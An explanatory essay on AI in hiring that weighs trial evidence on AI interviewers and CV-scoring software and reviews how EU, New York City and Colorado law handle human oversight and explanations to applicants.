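### AI interviews for programmers

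In the second set of trials, the software also assessed the answers. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, worked with micro1, an online recruitment platform that interviews applicants for technical jobs. In 30 to 40 minutes, its AI interviewer asks about each skill the job needs, follows up on the answers and sets a short coding task. The software then rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and sends the recruiter a report.

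The best-known result comes from a vacancy for a junior front-end engineer, who builds the parts of a website that users see. The job attracted 34,493 applicants, and the platform randomly invited about three-quarters of them to an AI interview. For the rest, recruiters had only the CV and a computer-generated score for how well its keywords matched the job. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and a hiring manager who didn't know which group anyone came from interviewed them all.

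Of the candidates shortlisted with AI interviews, 54% (19 people) passed the manager's interview, compared with 34% (12 people) of those shortlisted from CVs. If the AI interviews made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics widened the gap to 26 points and lowered that figure to 3%, but a difference of seven people is not much to base a hiring policy on.

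The other experiment is more convincing. Aka and colleagues took 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview, and randomly decided whose report the recruiter would see. Of the candidates shortlisted with reports, 46% passed the manager's interview, against 29% of those shortlisted without. With 140 finalists, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. Because everyone had completed the AI interview, the difference can't come from keener applicants being more likely to finish it. Each recruiter worked in only one group, though, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the recruiters.

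The reports seem to have helped because the CVs barely distinguished the candidates. Candidates shortlisted from CVs had an average match score of 92 (the highest anyone achieved was 96.5), but only 23% of them had reached at least "Mid-level" on every skill in the AI interview. Recruiters with the reports picked candidates with slightly lower match scores, about 48% of whom had reached that level.

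About 21% of the people who finished the AI interview for the front-end job had also listed a required skill on their CVs that the software then rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer read 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the software 96% of the time about whether the candidate had shown any command of a skill. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes a study in which AI first-round interviews saved time but couldn't tell when candidates were exaggerating. The two findings may be compatible, since software can ask a programmer to explain a piece of code but can't easily check a claim to have turned round a failing sales team.

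Passing the manager's interview is weaker evidence of good selection than doing the job well. AI and human interviews may both reward people who talk fluently about programming. The trials had no data on performance after hiring, and two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

Only a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview for the front-end job completed it. The researchers estimate that the interviews saved recruiters about 78 hours and took applicants about 4,170, or 53 hours for each hour saved. Those who dropped out were much like those who stayed, and their predicted chance of passing was about the same. Aka and colleagues also cite a trial with a more worrying pattern, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), in which requiring a recorded interview for an AI to assess cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%. The best-qualified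 applicants and women were especially likely to leave. If the best applicants leave, an employer may end up with worse hires even if it selects more accurately from those who remain.

The benefit probably also depends on the job. Using micro1's past records, Aka and colleagues built a model to predict who would pass the final interview. For junior jobs, the model ranked a candidate who passed above one who failed 62% of the time without the AI ratings and 79% of the time with them. For other jobs, the ratings raised the figure from 78% to 86%. An experienced engineer's record already contains much of what the interview would reveal. *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, a field experiment, found a benefit from another source of information, measures of applicants' behaviour.

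### Same questions or machine judgement?

In the Philippine trial, people rated every interview, which shows that an employer can gain from AI interviews without any machine judgement. Jabarian attributes the gain to consistency. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and the typical AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the typical human one. Both kinds of interviewer had the same guide, so the firm already had structured interviews on paper, but the software mostly followed the guide while tired or hurried people often didn't.

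This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Human recruiters ended interviews early more often than the AI did because the applicant lived too far away or failed some other requirement, which saves time but also reduces the number of topics covered. Once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores, the recruiter and other factors, the number of topics covered in human interviews no longer predicted who got an offer. Offers were still predicted by whether the interview was complete, meaning that it had a natural opening and close and covered at least eight topics. The researchers also measured the relevance of information by its association with job offers, so their analysis shows that the AI drew out what recruiters like to hear, which may not predict good work.

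Using AI in the trial also separated interviewing from rating. Recruiters rated the interviews they conducted themselves, but when the AI conducted one, the recruiter rating it had no rapport with the applicant to influence her and no first impression from the opening minutes to defend. After AI interviews, recruiters also gave less weight to their own interview ratings and more to the language test. A firm might get some of the same benefit by having one recruiter ask the questions and another rate the recording. The trial didn't test this, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using AI and how much from separating the two tasks.

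The micro1 trials can't separate the effect of consistent questioning from that of the software's ratings, because the report gave recruiters both together. Recruiters could open the video and transcript but usually didn't, so in practice they relied on the ratings. Neither experiment included recruiters who saw the answers without the ratings, or human interviewers who asked the same questions.

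To measure what machine judgement adds, a researcher would have to have software and trained people rate the same recorded answers, hire on each set of ratings, and follow the hires at work. Until someone does this, consistent questioning is the better explanation for the Philippine result, because it also fits the higher validity of structured interviews conducted by people.

Neither trial shows whether writing reasons helped. PSG's recruiters wrote a short justification for every interview they rated, whether a person or an AI had conducted it, so there was no comparison group that rated without writing. Their comments on AI-interviewed applicants were more positive, as were their ratings.

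### Scores that change and lists that leave people out

Consistency is the main advantage a formula has over a person, and some hiring software lacks it. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026. It created ten identical job advertisements for a technologist and ten invented applicants with identical CVs, and had each applicant apply for one of the jobs. It did the same for a legal officer's job.

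The same CV got different scores on both platforms. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Privacy International also had ChatGPT write a CV from the wording of the job description, and it scored higher than the human-written one despite naming no employers or universities. Neither platform explained much about how it scored CVs.

The group's results show that screening software can be inconsistent. They can't show how common the problem is or how accurate the scores are, because the group tested only two products on a few invented applicants and had no measure of who would do the job well. Suppose a system's scores would have a validity of .40 if it always gave the same CV the same score, but two rounds of scoring the same CVs correlate .70. The validity of a single score is then .40 × √.70, or about .33. Scoring each CV ten times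 and averaging would raise it to about .39, much as averaging several separate interviews makes gut feelings more useful. Averaging wouldn't remove the higher scores for AI-written CVs, because that error is the same every time.

An unstable score also makes an honest explanation difficult. If an applicant scored 58 on Monday but would have scored 74 on Tuesday, a recruiter can find equally convincing reasons in the CV for either score.

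Another study supports human oversight more strongly. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), by Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers, compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searched the CV database themselves, software matched candidates to jobs, or recruiters used both. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, the recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the software's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first reviewed the software's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

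This seems to contradict the laboratory finding that people copy an AI system's racial bias, but the tasks were different. The laboratory participants had to choose from five candidates in four minutes, while these recruiters could add people the software had missed. The recruiter study also compared three ways of working on a live platform, so the recruiters or vacancies in each may have differed. A balanced list also isn't necessarily made up of people who will do the job well.

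### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly relied on two safeguards, a person who can overrule the software and an explanation for the applicant.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their recommendations. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell applicants that the system is being used. Article 86 lets people who have received a significant adverse decision based on the system's output ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

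The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is older and covers fewer hiring decisions. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, and the preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but applicants must then usually be able to get a human to intervene, put their case and contest the decision.

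Two court rulings have widened these rights. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract, the court held that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. Both cases were about credit, but the reasoning could also apply to a recruiter who nearly always follows a score.

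New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but it doesn't require anyone to explain a decision. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the audit reports. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine the outcome, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The law also places no duties on software suppliers, who can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

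Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires employers to assess the AI system's effects and report any discrimination they discover to the state's attorney general within 90 days. They must also give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human.

| Rule | What the person who decides has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand the system, watch for over-reliance, overrule it where necessary | While deciding |
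| AI Act, Article 86 | Help the employer explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Afterwards, if the applicant asks |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reconsider an automated decision and hear the applicant's case | Afterwards, if the applicant objects |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Nothing, since the duties fall on the employer | Yearly audit |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Help the employer give the main reasons, and review appeals | After a rejection |

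The data protection rules have applied since 2018, and New York City has enforced its law since July 2023. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for all three articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which include Articles 14 and 26, until December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems. Colorado moved the start of its law from February to June 2026. Anyone relying on the AI Act or the Colorado law needs to check the current official text.

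### Legal reasons and better decisions

These laws exist mainly to protect applicants, and explanations can do that without improving anybody's judgement. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, notes that applicants judge a selection procedure partly by whether it is consistent and whether they get an explanation. Employers may also hope that a legal duty to explain will make recruiters choose better, but the accountability research gives little reason to expect that.

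In that research, people examined their own reasoning when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain it to an audience that was well informed, had unknown views and cared how they had reached the judgement. A recruiter can know beforehand that an applicant may ask for an explanation, but the other conditions are mostly missing. The recruiter knows that a rejected applicant wants a different result, and the applicant can't see the other candidates. The employer's lawyer will probably read the reply first and will want the explanation that is easiest to defend.

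Requests for explanations may also be rare. If 2% of rejected applicants ask for one, a recruiter who turns down 500 people a year will give ten explanations. That is more like a vague warning that somebody "may" ask for a justification than an appointment with an interested reviewer. The vague warning had no detectable effect in the experiment with Native and non-Native applicants. The recruiter will also explain only rejections, since successful applicants have no reason to complain, so she won't have to justify hiring an old teammate.

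Articles 14 and 26 apply while the recruiter is deciding, which is the right time, but neither requires her to record a reason for accepting or overruling a recommendation. An employer that demands reasons only for overrides, which creates a bias towards agreement, does so by choice. The articles focus on whether she is able to overrule the system, while the experiments found that people often overrule the wrong recommendations. Training could help if it covered the system's actual errors, but employers often don't know what these are. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that employers bear the legal responsibility while suppliers control the software, and that employers often receive only high-level summaries of how it works.

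New York City's approach fits the evidence on bias better than individual explanations do, at least in principle. The experiments on shifting criteria and on biased recommendations both found discrimination that no single decision would have revealed. An audit can reveal it by comparing groups. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 300 men and 45 of 300 women, or 20% and 15%. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the four-fifths (80%) threshold in long-standing US guidelines on employee selection. The employer then has to show that its procedure is related to the job, which comes closer to testing whether the procedure works than a duty to explain does. But audits need complete data. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 filed audits that found widespread under-reporting, partly because demographic information was missing.

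Article 86 could still improve an employer's records. To explain the AI's role truthfully, the employer has to know whether the recommendation changed the recruiter's mind, so it needs a record of what she thought before she saw the recommendation.

European data protection law is also in tension with the validation research, which favours combining scores by a fixed rule and allowing few exceptions. If software adds up the scores and nobody is allowed to override the total, the result may count as a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The same could apply when a recruiter has no information beyond the system's and sensibly follows it almost every time, because the recruiter's review could look like a formality.

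The right to contest a decision partly solves this problem, because it can bring in facts the formula lacked. A rejected applicant may reply that the software misread a date, or that she renewed her driving licence last week. These are broken legs in Meehl's sense, and the applicant is the person most likely to know about them. A reviewer who changes a decision only for facts of this kind gives the applicant a real hearing and loses little of the formula's accuracy. A reviewer who rereads the file and forms a new overall impression returns to holistic combination.
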